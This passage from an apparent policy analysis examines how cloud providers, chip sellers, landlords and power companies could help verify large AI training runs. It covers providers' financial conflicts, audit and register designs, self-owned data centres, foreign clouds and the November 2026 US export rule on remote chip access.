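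This calculation leaves out the risk of discovery. A concealed run that came to light a year later would probably hurt the share price more, so a sensible shareholder might prefer early disclosure. But the stake still gives Amazon a reason to hope there is nothing to report, so it may not look very hard.

Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, which limits their influence over Anthropic but doesn't change how much they would lose if the share price fell. The shares generally become ordinary voting shares when the owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so the lack of a vote shouldn't reduce their value much. Changes in that value also appear in the providers' own results. Amazon's private investments added $62.9 billion to its results between January and September 2026, mostly from Anthropic, according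 to Lichtenberg.

The providers also lend to AI developers and sell their models. OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion on 30 June 2026, about a quarter of what Microsoft had earned from it that year. By the same date, Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic and had another $15 billion available for it under a financing facility, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who bought its models through cloud companies' marketplaces, and the cloud company keeps a fee on each sale. If a regulator delayed a new model because of a cloud provider's report, that provider would lose some of its income.

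### Long contracts and dominant customers

Long contracts affect a provider's independence in two opposite ways. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon the committed sums "regardless of actual usage", so neither has to worry much about losing its business next month over an awkward report. But the providers only get that money if Anthropic can pay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal almost 25 years of revenue. Its suppliers are therefore counting on very fast growth to continue, and they need Anthropic to succeed even if they own no stake in it.

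These contracts also weaken the invoice as evidence. When a customer pays for what it uses, it will notice and dispute an inflated bill, and the provider will notice one that is too low. If the customer owes the same amount however much it uses, both sides have less reason to check the count of chip-hours. The provider presumably still keeps the count, since it needs to know which chips are free. An authority should ask for that count rather than the amount paid.

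Other contracts are easier to leave. SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, rents computing capacity at its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic. According to SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore lose $15 billion a year in revenue if a report it made annoyed Anthropic enough to end the deal.

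The problem is probably worst for specialist clouds, which mainly rent out AI chips and have few customers. CoreWeave, one of the largest, disclosed in its 2025 prospectus that 62 percent of its 2024 revenue came from Microsoft. A provider in that position could survive a fine for a missing report more easily than the loss of its main customer. Amazon, by contrast, would still have a very large business if Anthropic left.

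Public filings don't always show how dependent a provider is on a customer. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, traces Anthropic's computing deals through other companies' disclosures. It found a CoreWeave contract that the company reported at $6.8 billion in a press release but not in any of its filings with the US securities regulator. An authority that wants to know which providers depend on which developers will have to ask the companies directly.

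The same newsletter describes a financing company, with about $35 billion of debt, that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The company legally owns the hardware but probably has no engineers or power meters, so it could confirm little more than that Anthropic pays the rent. A reporting duty therefore has to fall on whoever runs the machines.

Each provider also sees only part of a developer's computing. Anthropic's commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to about $261 billion, a third of Mowshowitz's total, so even an honest report from Google would leave out most of Anthropic's computing.

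### Providers that are also rivals

Google sells its Gemini models to many of the same businesses that buy Anthropic's Claude, and Amazon sells its Nova models. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It says the resulting conflicts of interest are difficult to anticipate or mitigate. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into investments like these when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios in November 2026 that the investments create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

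Rivalry partly helps a cross-check, because a company that competes with its customer has less reason to cover up for it. The company might even exaggerate, but the customer would have good reason to object and its own copy of the invoices. It is hard to say whether Google would be influenced more by its investment in a customer or by its competition with that customer. The staff who manage its investments and the staff who sell Gemini would probably want different things, and the people filling in the report might never speak to either group.

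Rivalry also makes customers more secretive. Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies may learn things about its operations that help their own competing products. A developer worried about this has good reason to rent bare metal or use confidential computing, which would leave the provider with less detailed records. So a provider that competes with a developer may be more willing to report on it, but may also know less about what it is doing.

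### The case for trusting providers anyway

A large cloud company that lies to a government risks fines, criminal charges and the loss of business from its many government customers. If a false report protected Amazon's stake in Anthropic, shareholders would get most of the benefit, but the manager who signed it could go to prison, and few managers would take that risk to keep a customer happy.

Outside accountants also audit the providers' books for investors. This makes it hard to hide a whole contract, because the money and the chips both have to be recorded somewhere. But the audit is too coarse to catch a single training run. At $3 per chip-hour, 40 percent utilisation and a peak of 10^15 operations per second, a run of 10^26 operations takes 69 million chip-hours and costs about $208 million. That is 2 percent of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, and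 about 0.2 percent of its total revenue. More importantly, if a provider hid a training run by describing it as ordinary running of a finished model, the accountants would have no reason to object, because the revenue would be real and the accounts correct.

Employees may be a better safeguard. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez argue in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* that third-party reporting works in large firms because so many employees use the firm's real records, and any one of them can reveal the truth to the government. In their model, a large enough firm reports honestly even if penalties are low and audits are rare. This fits the Norwegian finding that inspections had more effect on small businesses.

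A simple calculation shows why size matters. If *n* people know that a report is false, and each independently has a probability *q* of telling the authority, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If *q* is 1 percent, the chance of exposure is 5 percent with five people and 63 percent with 100. These figures treat each person's chance as independent, which it isn't, because colleagues influence each other. A cluster of 20,000 chips requires salespeople, network engineers, technicians and billing staff, so 100 people could easily know that a customer is using it.

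But far fewer would know what the company told the government. A technician can see that the chips are running hot around the clock but has no way of knowing that a colleague in the legal department has written "no reportable training". The threat of exposure deters employers from misreporting wages because each employee knows their own pay and can see what the employer reported. The proposed cloud reports would have gone from the provider to the Commerce Department, and hardly anyone else would have needed to read them.

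For these reasons, Microsoft or Amazon is unlikely to send a government an invented number. A series of convenient judgements is more likely. The customer with 20,000 H100 chips for 90 days could carry out at most 3.1 × 10^26 operations with 8-bit numbers. If the provider assumes 30 percent utilisation, the run comes to 9.2 × 10^25 operations, which is below a threshold of 10^26, and the provider files nothing. If it assumes 35 percent, the total is 1.08 × 10^26 and it has to report. Both assumptions are reasonable, so a provider that owns part of the customer can choose the lower one every time without lying, and no accountant or whistleblower could call it fraud.

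### Raw records and outside audits

The simplest way to prevent this is to take the judgement away from the provider. The provider would send the authority the records needed to estimate the number of operations, rather than its own estimate. These records would show how many chips of each type each customer had in each hour, along with power and network traffic readings. The authority would then apply the same assumptions about utilisation to every customer, and would no longer depend on the provider's opinion of whether a job "could result" in a large model.

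The provider should make these records at the time, so that nobody can adjust them later to fit an explanation. Tax inspectors have faced this problem. When Danish officials visited businesses in 2004, a third of the unregistered workers they found said it was their first day, according to a study that Bjørneby and her colleagues cite. Norway introduced staff registers to counter that excuse. For a data centre, the provider could send the authority a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code calculated from the contents. The authority couldn't read the log from the code, but if it later demanded the log, it could recalculate the code to check whether anyone had changed an entry.

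A fingerprint only proves that the log hasn't changed. The provider could have written a false log in the first place, so someone from outside has to compare the logs with the machines. When Heim and colleagues wrote, no one had developed a practical system of random inspections under either Executive Order 14110 or the EU's proposed AI Act, which they considered a serious gap.

An inspector could choose a cluster and a week at random, then ask for the logs, the power readings and the electricity company's bills. The bills are useful because an electricity company usually has no stake in an AI developer. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, then 20,000 of them draw 28 megawatts. A log that shows such a cluster idle can't be right if the building used that much power and had no other tenants. The comparison is weaker in a shared building, because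 the inspector must first separate each customer's power use.

The authority should choose and pay the inspectors, perhaps from a fee on large clusters, so that their future work doesn't depend on the company they inspect. Large clusters are rare enough that the authority could afford to inspect a good share of them. If it inspected one in five at random each year, a provider that hid a run in the same cluster every year would have about a 49 percent chance of a visit to that cluster within three years. The authority should inspect providers more often when they have close financial ties to a customer. Providers could state in each report what stake they hold in the customer, how much they have lent it and how much of their revenue comes from it, and the authority could inspect those with the strongest ties every year.

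Even a good inspection of the provider can't show how much of the computing went into the declared model, because only the developer knows which jobs were failed experiments. In Kleven, Kreiner and Saez's model of taxation, third-party reporting works better if the government disallows losses that taxpayers report themselves, or audits them more strictly. The equivalent here would be to count all of a customer's measured computing as training unless the developer can document the rest. A developer that declared 4 × 10^25 operations when the records show 6 × 10^25 would have to produce the logs of the jobs that used the other 2 × 10^25. This would mean extra work for developers that use the same chips to serve millions of users, though they already have logs of that traffic.

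With little extra work, the provider could also have the engineer who runs the cluster and the manager who bills for it read and sign each report before filing it. Both would then know what the government had been told. At Google, which trains Gemini on its own machines, that engineer and manager would also work for the developer.

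## Developers that train in their own data centres

When Google trains a Gemini model, there is no cloud provider to report on it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would require a report only when there is a transaction. A developer that uses its own chips makes no such transaction, because nobody signs a contract or sends an invoice. Deleting the rule's exclusion for American customers would not change this.

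A transaction can still occur within a company. If a foreign subsidiary pays its American parent for computing, the parent is selling to a foreign person and would arguably have to report a large training run. But the parent decides whether its subsidiaries pay for computing.

Heim and colleagues tried to close this gap by counting companies that mainly supply their own computing, such as Meta, as compute providers. They write that a developer should not escape its duties by "failing to identify itself as a customer". Such a rule would produce a report for every large run, but the same company would write both the report and the declaration.

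### Who owns the chips

The best public figures are in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation. It estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with that of an Nvidia H100. The last column draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

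| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90 percent range | Who owned the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Cloud companies, mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta, apart from about 0.09 million rented |
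| SpaceX's xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Mostly xAI itself |

The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents used by the five developers, of which they rented about 3.0 million, or 49 percent. The share could be as low as 30 percent or as high as 64 percent if every error ran in the same direction, which is very unlikely. The figures also cover all of the developers' AI work, including experiments and serving users, so the rented share for training alone could be quite different.

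If an authority assumed a 50 percent chance that a large training run uses rented chips, it would be about right on average across the five developers but wrong for nearly every one of them. The chance is close to 100 percent for OpenAI and Anthropic, and was close to zero for Google. Cloud providers' reports would therefore give the authority a lot of information about OpenAI and Anthropic but very little about the other three developers.

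The rented share has probably risen since then. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's deal with SpaceX covers all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Counting Colossus 1 as rented would have raised the end-of-2025 share from 49 to 54 percent. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic's deals with SpaceX between May and October cover up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. Meta has also signed large contracts with Google, CoreWeave and other clouds, most of which had probably not started by the end of 2025.

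The arrangements have become mixed, as the largest sites show. These are Epoch AI's estimates for the end of November 2026, and the users come from its site-by-site data.

| Site | Owner | Users | Power of the computing equipment | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX's xAI | xAI, the coding tool Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 megawatts | 1.48 million |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 megawatts | 0.82 million |
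| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 megawatts | 1.02 million |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 megawatts | 0.77 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 megawatts | 0.77 million |

Prometheus is the only one of the five used only by its owner. If a cloud-reporting rule covered American customers, SpaceX would have to report Anthropic's training runs at Colossus 2 but not those of its own Grok models, even if both took place in the same building. Anthropic could reasonably complain that such a rule exposed its work to the government but not that of a direct competitor.

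### Between renting and owning

New Carlisle and Abilene each serve a single developer, but they still count as clouds under the 2024 proposal. The proposal's definition includes "dedicated" services, in which one customer gets the whole of a physical machine, and nothing in it suggests an exception for a customer who takes a whole campus. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, one such campus, now under construction, will hold about 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, almost three times what OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025. Oracle would be the one to report on that campus, because it owns the chips there.

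A site with one tenant is also easier to check against power records, because all of the building's power use belongs to that tenant.

Anthropic is now moving further from the ordinary cloud. Forlini describes its Anthropic Direct strategy, which the company presents as a way to depend less on suppliers that are also its competitors. She calls it "essentially standing up its own data centers", but Anthropic will not own most of what is in them. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By 30 June, it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun. The company leases the chips directly and has contractors run them in dedicated buildings, the first of which opened in 2026.

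The chips, building and technicians a developer uses to train a model may each come from a different company. In August 2026, Macquarie (2026) announced a venture called Theseus Infrastructure, which will develop data centres and lease them to Anthropic. Funds managed by Macquarie and the Singaporean state investor GIC will own the venture. Anthropic's prospectus also names Fluidstack, which develops and operates data centres for Anthropic. A third company may own the chips Anthropic trains on.

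It is unclear which of these would be the cloud provider under the 2024 draft. The building's owner would not be, since it supplies space, power and cooling, and the definition requires "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources". The company that leases out the chips does supply processing in a sense, but under the definition the customer "typically does not manage or control most of the underlying hardware", and a customer that leases equipment usually does control it. The best candidate is the contractor that runs the machines, because the draft includes services in which the provider only has to keep the product available. The contractor could reply that it maintains Anthropic's computers and sells no computing to anyone, and a court might agree.

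In colocation, a developer installs its own chips in someone else's building. In the draft's fourth example, the company training the model reports and the building's owner does not, but the company reports only because it is training the model for a foreign client. If it trained the model for itself, it would not be selling anything, and the only transaction would be renting the building. Neither party would then report, because the landlord isn't a cloud provider.

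The table assumes that the rule covered American customers.

| Arrangement | Who runs the machines | Who would report |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company's campus with one tenant | The cloud company | The cloud company |
| Leased chips in a dedicated building | A contractor | Perhaps the contractor |
| The developer's chips in a rented building | Usually the developer | Nobody |
| The developer's own site | The developer | Nobody |

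OpenAI's largest new site could fall into more than one of these rows. In June 2026, *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026) described the company as turning from building to renting. In August, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported what is presumably the same deal. Ten gigawatts is more than five times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If SB Energy supplies only buildings and power, it is a landlord and would have nothing to report. If it or another company supplies working computers, that company is a cloud provider.

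### A register of large clusters

The most direct remedy is to require anyone who possesses a large computing cluster to register it. Executive Order 14110 required this, and the Commerce Department's September 2024 proposal would have required it regularly. Regulators would have few companies to supervise, since Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

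Outsiders can already compile a rough register. Epoch AI covers 99 sites, using satellite images, building permits and other public sources. It can estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building. But Epoch AI notes that images may not show who owns or uses the chips. For example, its data lists no user for CoreWeave's site in Denton, Texas, which Epoch AI expected to hold about 250,000 H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026. An official register would settle this by including a question about who owns and uses the chips.

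A register of these data centres would need frequent updates. Meta's Prometheus began in 2017 as an ordinary data centre and switched to AI in early 2025. In January, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported Epoch AI's projection that the site's power would rise from 319 megawatts to more than 1,360 by late 2026. Epoch AI's figure for the end of November is 676 megawatts of computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent at a typical site, which would bring the total to only about 810 to 1,010 megawatts. Either Meta built more slowly than expected or Epoch AI revised its method. A register based on construction plans would have been just as wrong.

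Even an accurate register shows only where a cluster is and how much it could do. Colossus 2 has a peak of about 2.9 × 10^21 operations per second with 8-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation, it would reach the old reporting threshold in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 2.9 \times 10^{21}} \approx 86{,}000\ \text{seconds}$$

or about one day. In a year it could complete more than 360 such runs. If xAI declared three, the register would confirm that it had enough chips, but would say almost nothing about whether there had been a fourth.

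### What chip sellers, landlords and power companies know

A register relies on owners to list everything they have. Chip sellers could help check those lists, because they know how many chips they delivered, to whom and when. Their public statements are much less detailed. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. Records of each order would remove most of the guesswork.

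The duty would have to cover more than Nvidia. Google's own chips, called TPUs, made up about three quarters of its AI computing at the end of 2025. Google designs them and Broadcom delivers them, so Broadcom would have to report too. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the first buyer may be a company that assembles servers and sells them on, so the authority would have to follow the chips to the final customer.

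Delivery records and a register can also differ simply because chips take weeks or months to install. Epoch AI estimates that only 69 percent of the AI computing capacity Google owned at the end of 2025 was running. To avoid mistaking uninstalled chips for hidden ones, an official would need to compare the register with deliveries from several months earlier.

Deliveries also don't show what the chips are used for. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used between 32 and 67 percent of Google's working AI computing, with a middle estimate of 46 percent. The rest served cloud customers and products such as advertising. Meta similarly divides its fleet between its AI laboratory and the systems that choose what people see on its social networks. The companies presumably track this split internally, since Alphabet, Google's parent, has told investors that about half of its computing for machine learning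 serves its cloud business. An authority could ask for the same accounts in more detail. Managers who compete for chips have some reason to keep these accounts accurate, although they all work for the developer.

A landlord knows who its tenant is, when the lease begins and how much power the building can supply. Cape Fear Advisors found a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky in a public filing by the data-centre company TeraWulf. An official can estimate the number of chips from the power, but only roughly. New Carlisle has about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment, and Abilene has about 1,240. At those rates, the Kentucky site could hold between 316,000 and 496,000 H100-equivalents if all 401 megawatts went to computing equipment. Newer chips would raise both figures.

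Power companies' meter readings are more useful than their contracts. Developers sometimes request power without firm plans to build, creating what GlobeSt calls "phantom data centers", which don't show up in meter readings. But some of Anthropic's planned sites will burn natural gas in their own generators, according to Global Data Center Hub, so the local power company may meter little of the electricity they use. A reporting rule would have to cover whoever runs the generators or whoever supplies their gas.

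The records are more useful together. Suppose a developer registers a site with 100,000 H100s, but chip sellers report delivering 150,000 to it a year ago. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, cooling included, the registered chips need at most 140 megawatts. If the site's meter reads 200 megawatts for weeks, the 50,000 unregistered chips are probably there and running. The official would still not know whether they had been used to train anything.

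To learn that, the official would need records of what the chips were doing. The fast power readings that Kimpson and colleagues studied don't require a cloud provider, but a developer that owns the building is free to install a battery that hides the signal. The alternative is to compare the developer's own job logs with the meter readings, but no outside company keeps a second set of logs at a site like Prometheus.

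### Would reporting push developers to build?

Few developers would build their own data centres just to avoid a reporting rule that applied only to clouds, though nobody seems to have tested this. According to Epoch AI, the largest sites cost tens of billions of dollars (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*), and even the fastest take up to two years to go from empty land to operation (*AI data centers*). A training report takes a provider some hours of work. Building to avoid the rule is even less likely while OpenAI and Anthropic can't get enough computing power.

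A developer that wanted to hide a training run could build a smaller data centre. Renting 20,000 chips for 90 days costs about $130 million at $3 per chip-hour. Buying them might cost $800 million, assuming $40,000 per chip including the building. The developer would still have the chips afterwards, so secrecy would cost less than the difference between the two. A large company or a government could afford this, but would have to start a year or more before the run.

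Companies that already own clusters have a much cheaper option. Meta and Google both own and rent chips, with Google renting from SpaceX even though it has the largest fleet. Either company could use its own chips for a training run it didn't want reported and serve customers from the rented ones. This would cost almost nothing and could happen within days. A rule that covered only clouds would therefore probably affect where existing companies train more than what they build.

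A rule that defines a cloud provider as narrowly as the 2024 draft does could also change how developers write their contracts. Anthropic chose to lease chips and buildings for commercial reasons, but that arrangement might take its training outside such a rule. Another developer could copy the arrangement to avoid reporting, paying only for legal advice and without moving any chips. Commerce could prevent this by placing the reporting duty on whoever operates a cluster above a certain size, whatever the contract calls the service. Anthropic's contractor would then have to report even if it described its work as maintenance.

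## Foreign clouds and the reach of US rules

A developer can avoid having its training run reported by renting from a cloud provider the rule doesn't cover. The 2024 proposal applied to US providers and their foreign branches, but the Bureau of Industry and Security expressly left out their foreign subsidiaries. Foreign cloud companies operating outside the United States also had no duties under the proposal unless they resold a US provider's service.

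### Who signs the contract

A branch is the same legal company working in another country, while a subsidiary is a separate company that the parent owns. The largest American cloud providers mostly sell abroad through subsidiaries. A European customer of Amazon Web Services usually signs with Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, a Luxembourg company. Google's European cloud customers sign with Google Cloud EMEA Limited, and Microsoft's with Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, both Irish companies. In much of Asia, Google sells through a company in Singapore, and Amazon has local companies in countries such as Japan and India.

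Read literally, the proposal would therefore have exempted much of the business that Commerce wanted to cover. Fjordmodell, the hypothetical Norwegian developer with a contract for 50,000 chips, would probably have signed with a Luxembourg or Irish company, even if the chips were in Virginia.

Commerce could have replied that the American parent still offers the service, since it designs the product and often runs the machines. Or Commerce could have treated the subsidiary as a foreign reseller of its parent's computing. The subsidiary would then have reported to the parent and the parent to Commerce, with nearly the same result. Neither reply works well if the subsidiary owns the chips, employs the technicians and signs the contract. A provider that wanted to avoid reporting could have arranged its business that way.

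A final rule could fix this by covering every cloud company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Export rules already apply that test to customers. The final rule would still leave out cloud companies with foreign parents.

### Where a developer can rent abroad

In a census published in 2025, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu found that the large public clouds had regions with AI chips for rent in only about 30 countries, and that American or Chinese companies ran most of those regions. A region is a group of data centres that a provider offers to customers as one location. The census does not show how many chips there are, and it leaves out smaller specialist clouds.

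Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so foreign clouds owned at most about 29 percent. They owned much less than that, because the 29 percent also includes specialist American clouds such as CoreWeave, developers such as xAI, and companies that don't rent out computing power.

Even so, a developer needs only one suitable cluster. At 40 percent utilisation, about 32,500 H100 chips can perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is roughly half a percent of the computing power that the five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025. A single well-funded foreign cloud could supply that many chips.

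The Wall Street Journal described two much smaller rentals in 2025. In March of that year, four engineers from a Chinese AI company flew to Kuala Lumpur with 15 hard drives each, holding 4.8 petabytes of training data in total. Their company had rented about 300 servers containing Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. Carrying the drives avoided a slow transfer over the internet, so anyone monitoring the cluster's outside connection for a large inflow of training data would have missed it.

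In the other case, the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought 32 server racks holding about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for around $100 million and rented them to INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. Neither arrangement appears to have broken US export rules at the time. The 2024 proposal would not have required a report on either, because the companies renting out the chips were not American.

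The best-known company in this trade, Megaspeed of Singapore, is a less clear case. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. The $12 billion is for chips that Megaspeed bought, so it doesn't measure how much computing Chinese developers rented. If Megaspeed did send chips to China, a cloud report would not have helped, because whoever received them had no need to rent.

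### Would customers leave American clouds?

Cloud companies have warned since 2021 that identity checks would drive foreign customers to foreign providers. If those customers left, a reporting rule would no longer cover the customers it targets, and American companies would lose the revenue.

Nobody can test this directly, because no training-report rule has ever been in force. The nearest evidence comes from Europe, where politicians and businesses have complained for years about the US government's access to data in American clouds. Synergy Research Group, which tracks the industry, estimated that European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to about 15 percent in 2022. So most customers seem to care more about price and quality than about US government access to their data.

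That evidence covers ordinary customers, such as banks and retailers. A developer hiding a training run would care a great deal about being reported and would have the means to move. Cloud providers under a reporting rule would therefore probably keep nearly all of their honest foreign customers but lose some of the dishonest ones. That is good for the industry, but it would make the reports less useful as a cross-check.

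A developer that moves to a foreign cloud may still be subject to American law. Indosat, for example, is an Indonesian company that uses Nvidia chips, and the United States can regulate a foreign company's use of American chips even if it has no authority over the company's cloud business.

### How the November 2026 rule works

US export controls apply to goods, software and technology, and can still apply to a chip after it changes owners several times. For years, however, they did not cover the computing done on it. Wiley's law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in January 2009 that providing cloud computing power was not subject to export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A company that could not legally buy a chip could therefore rent one in another country.

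The Bureau began to narrow this gap in May 2025 with a policy statement on training, issued the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, an unenforced Biden-era plan to license AI chips worldwide. The Bureau warned that an exporter might need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud provider would use the chips to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, and that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This was hard to apply because a chip seller would have to know, before a model was trained, what the cloud provider's customer intended to do with it.

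A year later, on 31 May 2026, the Bureau issued guidance about buyers. It confirmed that an existing licence requirement for advanced chips depends on where a company is headquartered, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needs a licence just as its parent does. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had, so renting chips remained easier than buying them.

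The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes most of that route. It requires a licence to export advanced chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country when the party doing so has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre serving certain customers. The customers in question are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5. That group is the US list of countries under arms embargoes and has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea. The data centre must give them access, directly or indirectly, to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide applications case by case. (Readers who look up the rule will find "Super Intelligence" where they expect "Artificial Intelligence", because a 2026 executive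 order changed the government's vocabulary.)

Wiley reads the rule as narrowing the old position on cloud services without overturning it. This is more careful than some news reports, which described the rule as treating remote access as an export. A licence is still required only for a transfer of chips, but export law counts a change in how someone uses a chip abroad as a transfer, even if the chip stays in its rack. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips to serve Malaysian hospitals and later rents them to a Chinese AI developer, it has made a transfer and needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies whether or not the company holding the chips took part in the original export.

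Export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster explains that the new control has no such exemption. A server maker therefore also can't avoid the control by building a few American chips into a mostly foreign machine.

Only one type of work is exempt. Data centres need no licence for "commercial recommender systems", which pick products for an online shop or videos for a social network. The Bureau exempted these on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters because several of China's largest technology companies depend on such systems. But the chips that run them can train language models at other times. A data centre relying on the exemption would have to know which its customer was doing, and cloud providers have trouble establishing that even when the customer isn't trying to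 deceive them.

### Existing customers and five more countries

Data centres that already provided this much computing to such customers before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This presumably means they would get no more American chips, which is serious for a company whose business is renting out the latest ones. It is less clear from the wording whether continuing without a licence would itself be a violation.

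Operators could reasonably object that the rentals were lawful when they agreed to them. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements as "significant but contestable", and the Bureau's own opinions from 2009 and 2014 would help an operator contest them. The timetable is also tight, because an operator has to hold the licence by the deadline, not merely apply for it, and so depends on how quickly the Bureau works. Public comments close on 19 January 2027, 29 days before the deadline, so any changes made in response will probably come too late for existing customers.

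The deadline has a side effect that helps an authority interested in training runs, because every operator that wants to keep a large Chinese customer has to come forward at about the same time. By February, Commerce could have the first official list of large offshore rentals to Chinese companies, although operators that drop their customers or ignore the rule won't be on it.

A separate part of the rule now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The Bureau considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, where someone sends the chips on to a forbidden buyer. Companies with an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

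This exemption treats subsidiaries the opposite way from the 2024 proposal. The proposal would not have covered Amazon's Singaporean subsidiary, because it is a foreign company, but for the chip licence it counts as American because its parent is. It can therefore get new chips in Singapore more easily than a local competitor, which partly makes up for any customers it loses.

The monthly reports are the closest the rule comes to a regular flow of data. They cover deliveries, so they could help check a register of large clusters in those five countries, but only for American companies. A Malaysian cloud's chips would appear in licence files instead.

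### How much computing 12,000,000 TPP is

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The threshold therefore corresponds to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758\ \text{H100 chips}$$

Nvidia's Blackwell chips rate roughly 36,000 to 40,000 TPP each, so 300 to 333 of them reach the threshold. Indosat's 2,300 total at least 83 million TPP, about seven times the threshold. If the 300 rented servers in Malaysia each had eight H100s, they totaled about 38 million TPP.

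Compared with the training runs that the 2024 proposal was after, this is tiny. With 16-bit numbers, 12,000,000 TPP is a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, whichever chips supply it. At 40 percent utilisation, reaching 10^26 operations would take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 7.5 \times 10^{17}} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds}$$

or more than ten years. Training entirely with 8-bit numbers would halve that. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is more attainable, but would still take a little over a year with 16-bit numbers.

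A developer using one data centre could not train a very large model in a reasonable time without crossing the threshold. This is a great improvement on the interim test in Executive Order 14110, which a developer could avoid by training for longer on a cluster just under the limit. That limit was roughly 70 to 130 times the new threshold, depending on the bit length of the numbers used in the calculations.

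Smaller models can still be important. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, which drew worldwide attention at the end of 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with the same computing speed but slower connections. A customer with 758 H100s could use that many chip-hours in about five months without its data centre needing a licence. A developer using 2026 methods would presumably get a better model from the same number of chip-hours. The threshold therefore can't stop Chinese companies from training capable models abroad, though it keeps them well below the scale of the leading American laboratories.

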